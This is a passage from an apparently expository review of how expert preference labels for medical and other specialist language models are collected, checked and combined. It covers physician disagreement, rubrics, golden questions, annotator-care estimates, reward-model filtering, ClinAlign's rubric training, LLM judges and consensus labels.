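The easiest remedy is to give experts the facts they would otherwise have to guess. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed about twice as often on cases with missing context or ambiguous wording as on cases with no uncertainty. If better prompts lowered the first group's disagreement rate to the second's, disagreement across all 8,526 classified cases would fall by nearly a third, from 19.2% to 13.3%. This estimate is optimistic because Borgohain and Mariathas compared existing prompts rather than rewriting them, and vague prompts may be harder in other ways.

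For the warfarin question, the missing context might be the date and result of the last clotting test. But real patients and doctors leave out such details too, and a model trained only on complete prompts never learns to ask for them. A team could keep some prompts incomplete and tell its experts to prefer the answer in which the model asks for the missing fact.

A rubric takes more work. *RubricsTree* (2026) breaks the evaluation of health assistants into yes/no items. An automatic evaluator agreed more closely with six experts when it used these items than when it scored by general principles, with the intraclass correlation rising from 0.291 to 0.876 and kappa from 0.431 to 0.787. The gain is large, but as with MKA's checklists, it doesn't show that the criteria are the right ones.

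Some qualities remain hard to judge even with a rubric. In *MATRI* (2026), maternal health experts used a rubric to rate a health assistant's answers, and their agreement (weighted kappa) was 0.45 for correctness but only 0.14 for communication quality. Rewording criteria that are already yes/no probably won't reduce disagreement much. Physicians in HealthBench disagreed more about criteria that called for a value judgement, but the criteria's wording and the answer's length together explained only about 1% of the variation in disagreement.

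### Training and planted questions

Training can teach a procedure, but it may not change an expert's priorities. The three psychiatrists still agreed poorly after 90 minutes of practice and discussion. In *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, four annotators discussed their first round of labels and wrote a ranked list of criteria, with factual accuracy at the top and clarity at the bottom. Their kappa was 0.72 overall and 0.62 on close pairs. There are no separate figures from before and after the discussion, so how much it helped is unknown, but later annotators can at least use the list as a guide.

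A golden question is a pair with a known answer that a team mixes in with ordinary pairs to catch careless labelling. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) set two conditions for a good one: the answer must be clear enough that any careful annotator would give it, and the question must look like the rest of the work. An instruction such as "Please select the first option" meets the first condition but not the second, because annotators can easily recognise it as a check.

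One way to find golden questions is to run a reward model over the unlabelled pairs and take those whose predicted preference probability is furthest from 0.5. On most of the six datasets examined, the reward model matched the human label on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most confident about. The proposal is to use a few tens of questions, up to about a hundred, and have experts check the final selection.

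They tested the idea with 90 annotators on Prolific. For each type of check, they compared people who answered every planted question correctly with people who missed at least one. The gap in accuracy on the ordinary questions was larger when the planted questions were golden questions than when they were explicit instructions. Golden questions were therefore better at identifying careful annotators, though this comparison doesn't show that they made anyone more careful.

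Golden questions that a general reward model labels with high confidence will catch a pharmacist who has stopped reading, but not one who doesn't know that a drug interacts with warfarin. A team should therefore write some golden questions itself, based on settled points in its field. These add proportionally more work when each expert labels fewer pairs. Thirty golden questions add 12% to the work of an expert who labels 250 pairs, but would more than double the work of Eeyore's professionals, who supplied about 25 pairs each.

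### Estimating care without an answer key

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, estimate an annotator's quality on pairs that have no known answer. In their model, the annotator reads a pair carefully with probability $\eta$ and otherwise flips a coin. A company can compare the labels with an expert's, or show the annotator some pairs twice. The chances that the two labels match are

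$$P_{\text{expert}} = \frac{1 + \bar c\,\eta}{2}, \qquad P_{\text{repeat}} = \frac{1 + (1-\delta)\,\eta}{2}.$$

Here $\bar c$ measures how much a careful annotator and the expert agree beyond chance, and $\delta$ is the probability that a careful annotator has to guess when the pair is shown again. If an annotator gives the same label again on 90 of 100 pairs and $\delta$ is 0.05, the second formula gives $\eta = 0.8/0.95$, or about 0.84.

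The expert check works badly when good experts often disagree. Suppose two careful experts agree on 71% of pairs, as GDPval's graders did, so that $\bar c = 0.42$. An annotator who is always careful matches the expert on 71% of pairs, and one who is careful 80% of the time matches on 66.8%. Telling these two annotators apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction takes about 1,300 checked pairs. With repeated pairs and $\delta = 0.05$, the corresponding rates are 97.5% and 88%, and about 70 pairs are enough.

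Liu, Wang and colleagues used preference probabilities from real datasets and found that even an ideal expert check needs 100 to 500 pairs per annotator on three of four datasets. They point out that a company with the budget for this could hire the experts to do the labelling instead.

Repeated pairs have a serious weakness, because the model represents carelessness as choosing at random. An annotator who always picks the longer answer will repeat every label and appear perfectly careful, as will one who remembers their first choices. Golden questions whose correct answer is the shorter one would catch annotators who always pick the longer answer, and leaving a few days between repeats would make first choices harder to remember.

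Both papers also consider how to pay annotators for accuracy. If annotators get a fixed bonus for passing a quality test, they can reduce their effort until they only just pass. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that when effort can vary continuously, pay that rises steadily with measured quality is more efficient than a fixed bonus. Monitoring four times as many pairs cuts the company's loss from not observing effort directly to about a quarter under steadily rising pay, but only to slightly under half with a fixed bonus. These results assume that annotators weigh money against effort, which may not be true of a hospital pharmacist who labels pairs for an afternoon.

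### Second labels or new pairs?

Suppose a team can collect 300 expert judgements and each expert mislabels a random 18% of pairs. By the formula in *Provably Robust DPO*, 300 pairs with one label each are worth about 120 clean pairs. If three experts label each of 100 pairs instead, the majority label is wrong about 9% of the time, and the set is worth about 70 clean pairs. So when errors are random, expert time is usually better spent labelling new pairs than adding second and third labels to the same ones.

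*ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit from variety, although it used rubrics and reinforcement learning. With total training computation fixed, its medical model kept improving as the number of distinct questions rose from 1,000 to 20,000, with the largest gains below 5,000.

Some pairs still need to be labelled more than once. A team that labels every pair once cannot measure agreement between experts, and errors in the test set distort every later comparison. A reasonable plan is to have several experts label the test pairs and a sample of the training pairs.

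### Settling disputes or dropping them

When experts disagree on a label, many teams ask another expert to decide. This works well if someone has overlooked a fact. For example, an expert who missed a warfarin interaction will probably change the label once a colleague mentions it. On hard cases, the deciding expert may only be adding another opinion.

In *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026), five emergency physicians independently rated how urgently the person in each case needed care, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now. A reviewing physician then looked at 20 of the most disputed cases and agreed with the panel's median rating in only 6. The same physician agreed with GPT-5.4 in 10 of them. GPT-5.4 had seen all the panel's ratings before choosing.

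A team can also drop disputed items. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.545 across all 667 cases the panel rated. Linzmayer and colleagues set aside the 217 cases with the most disagreement, which had an alpha of 0.041, and alpha for the rest was 0.863. As with HelpSteer3-Preference's cleaned labels, part of this rise is automatic, because the cases were removed for their disagreement.

The filter also changes the mix of cases. It set aside 48% of the cases whose median rating was to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, but only about 20% of those rated as emergencies. It also removed 37% of the messages that patients posted on a medical forum. These cases are for testing models, but applying the same filter to training pairs would remove many of the questions on which people most need advice.

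Dropping disputed pairs can improve a model's average score. In experiments by Gao, Alon and Metzler, keeping only pairs with a clear gap in quality helped when labelling errors were concentrated on close pairs. However, a team that filters its test set the same way won't notice that the model has become worse at borderline questions.

Linzmayer and colleagues kept their disputed cases as a separate test, which is better than deleting them. A training team can do the same with disputed pairs and look for the causes of disagreement. Some pairs will need a fuller prompt or a clearer rubric, and may then be suitable for training.

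### Keeping the spread of opinion

A team can train on the share of experts who preferred each output instead of choosing one label. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that these soft labels suit a model that already produces probabilities. Models don't seem to learn the extent of expert disagreement on their own. On the disputed urgency cases, none of twelve language models closely matched the spread of the physicians' ratings, and their answers were generally more concentrated.

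*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains reward models on vote shares from four preference datasets. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains a group of reward models so that the share that prefers an output matches the share of annotators who prefer it. If three of four psychiatrists favour a reply, about three-quarters of the reward models should favour it. This can keep different standards separate, but developers still have to decide which reward models guide the final system.

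Vote shares are expensive to collect and imprecise with small panels. A slip also counts the same as a considered objection. The two reward-model studies used general-purpose data, so the benefit for a specialist model is unproven.

### Filtering with a reward model

*When Data is the Algorithm* tested whether filtering can improve existing data without relabelling. The researchers combined five open datasets and kept a pair only if the prompt was well written, the preferred output had a fairly high score, and a reward model also rated that output as better. The table gives averages over 14 benchmarks for two models. TuluDPO was the best of the original datasets.

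| Preference data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| First filtered mixture, 170,000 pairs | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| Final filtered mixture, 190,000 pairs | 56.04 | 62.05 |

The final mixture, UltraMix, was 30% smaller than TuluDPO but produced better results on the two original models and six others, with gains of 1.1 to 2.5 points. The first version barely improved Llama and lowered both original models' scores on following instructions, apparently because strict filtering had removed useful examples. The researchers then added 17,000 pairs on mathematics and code, and 3,000 on information seeking and reasoning, some with less polished prompts. The improvement therefore comes from the choice of tasks and sources as well as from removing doubtful labels.

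This kind of filter is risky for expert data. When Lyu and colleagues asked physicians to relabel medical pairs from general-purpose datasets, the physicians' choices matched the original users' labels only 60–64% of the time. A reward model trained on ordinary users' preferences could therefore remove the pairs where the physicians' expertise made a difference. A team can use such a filter to choose pairs for an expert to recheck, but shouldn't delete pairs based on the filter alone.

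### Correcting rubrics instead of choosing answers: ClinAlign

A preference for one answer over another doesn't show that either is safe. *I Can't Believe It's Not Safer* analysed 18,685 comparisons by 736 clinicians and found that models the clinicians often preferred could still give harmful or inaccurate answers at substantial rates. A rubric can check safety directly, and Lyu and colleagues used rubrics for training.

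Three physicians chose the better of two answers to each of 7,034 medical questions, and the majority decided. All three agreed in 55.2% of cases, and the overall kappa was 0.47. GPT-5.1 then drafted rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria that fitted the majority's choice. One physician corrected each draft and another checked the changes, and they repeated this until both accepted the rubric. About three-quarters of the rubrics passed in the first round, and none needed more than three rounds.

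The work took 111 physicians 632 hours and cost $15,173, or about five and a half minutes and $2 per question. If that time covers both the three preference labels and the rubric review, physicians spent only about a minute on each task. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators needed seven minutes to rank two long answers, so some of the physicians may have read quickly.

The team also grouped recurring criteria and worked with physicians to turn them into 119 general principles. These depend on the urgency of the question, how much information is missing, the user's expertise and the type of task. One principle for uncertain cases is to avoid a definite diagnosis when only an examination could settle it. GPT-5.1 used the principles to write rubrics for another 16,872 questions without a physician reviewing each one.

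The team trained with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method from the infertility study. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored the answers against the rubrics. The table gives results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and its last two columns show results on LLMEval-Med, a separate medical test.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench, hard questions | HealthBench, all | Safety and ethics | Medical reasoning |
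|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 40.6 | 66.1 | 39.2 |
| Machine drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 85.3 | 39.2 |
| Drafts corrected by physicians | 22.9 | 51.0 | 81.7 | 46.1 |
| Written from the principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 80.7 | 42.2 |
| Written from the principles, with 16,872 more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 87.2 | 44.7 |

The machine drafts alone gained 16.0 points on the hard questions, compared with 17.7 for the corrected rubrics. Physicians' corrections added more to the overall HealthBench score and to reasoning, but the safety score was 3.6 points lower than with the drafts alone. This seems to conflict with Lyu and colleagues' view that the corrections made safety-critical behaviour more consistent. The drafts also depended on the physicians' preferences, so the experiment doesn't show what a model could achieve without physicians.

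The principles did about as well as the individually corrected rubrics on the same questions, and adding questions improved every score. This is the best evidence here that limited expert time can cover a much larger dataset. Training on the larger set raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score on the hard questions from 15.0 to 33.4.

HealthBench also scores answers against rubrics, so this kind of training may suit the test especially well. In a separate trial, SFT on answers written to satisfy HealthBench's own rubrics improved scores on the training questions but not reliably on new ones. Lyu and colleagues did not report a model trained with DPO on the physicians' 7,034 choices, so their results don't show whether correcting rubrics works better than choosing between answers.

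### What LLM judges save, and what they inherit

At the same rate per question, physician review of the additional 16,872 questions would have cost about $36,000. An LLM judge avoids most of that expense, and its agreement with experts is sometimes close to the experts' agreement with each other. The table includes results from *MHSafeEval* (2026), a safety test for models that act as counsellors.

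| Study and task | Judge and human raters | Human raters with each other |
|---|---|---|
| *MHSafeEval*, harmful counselling replies | 78–87% agreement, kappa 0.33–0.39 | Not given |
| *What Users Cannot See*, emotional support | Kappa 0.63–0.72 with the average of two experts | Kappa 0.40–0.80 |
| Linzmayer and colleagues, urgency conveyed by an answer | 75% and 84% agreement | 73% agreement |
| *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, better tutor reply | 58–66% agreement | Kappa 0.72 |

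In the counselling study, agreement was around 80% but kappa was low, so chance could explain much of that agreement. Comparing a judge with the average of two experts also makes the judge look better, because averaging removes some of each expert's variation.

Agreement can also vary widely within one task. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three judges with a human consensus on replies to users with signs of psychosis. Overall kappa ranged from 0.56 to 0.75, but kappa on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. A team should therefore check agreement on each criterion and leave those with low agreement to experts.

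A judge trained for the task can do better than a general one. A combination of three large proprietary models matched human preferences between tutor replies 67% of the time, while a reward model trained for the task, with only 0.5 billion parameters, matched them 74% of the time. The annotators had degrees in computer science or language processing, so neither figure measures agreement with teachers. *A Human-Centric Pipeline for Aligning Large Language Models with Chinese Medical Ethics* describes an evaluator that was trained on expert labels and was over 97% accurate within its domain. The project then used it to help align a 7-billion-parameter model.

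Such a judge also learns its experts' shared biases and can apply them to thousands of new pairs. Where experts barely agree, as on communication quality in maternal health, there is no reliable standard for training or testing the judge. Judges are most useful for narrow criteria that experts have already agreed on, with regular checks on close cases.

### Should experts' views become one label?

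A single consensus label is practical because DPO requires one preferred output, majority voting removes many random mistakes, and patients usually need one clear answer to a question. Lyu and colleagues used the majority's choice even for the 44.8% of pairs on which their physicians split two to one, and their model still improved a great deal.

Jafari and colleagues object that consensus labels can be "arithmetic compromises" between incompatible ways of practising. They recommend methods that preserve disagreement and learn from it. Their objection applies most directly to average scores, since a majority vote selects an answer that somebody preferred. But majority votes across different pairs can also combine into a standard that no expert holds.

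Suppose three psychiatrists rank three replies to a distressed user. The first reply gives a crisis line, the second invites the user to keep talking, and the third asks about family and culture.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrist 1 | Crisis line | Keep talking | Family and culture |
| Psychiatrist 2 | Keep talking | Family and culture | Crisis line |
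| Psychiatrist 3 | Family and culture | Crisis line | Keep talking |

Two of the three psychiatrists prefer the crisis line to keeping the user talking, two prefer keeping the user talking to asking about family, and two prefer asking about family to the crisis line. Each psychiatrist has a consistent ranking, but the majority labels form a cycle. Bradley–Terry fits these labels best by giving all three replies the same score, so the model learns no preference among them, even though every psychiatrist had a clear one.

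*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) argues that labels always contain some noise and that only some disagreement is informative. Showing experts the same pair twice could help separate the two. If an expert reverses a label on the second reading, the first label was probably a slip or the pair was a close call, and a majority vote is a sensible way to settle it. If the expert gives the same label again for the same reason, the disagreement with other experts is more likely to be one of principle.

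Where experts disagree on principle, whoever is responsible for the model has to choose a standard. A health service could decide, for example, that every reply about suicide must give a crisis line first, and ask all its experts to label by that rule. Some would still disagree with the rule, but the labels would be consistent, and critics could see what the service had chosen.
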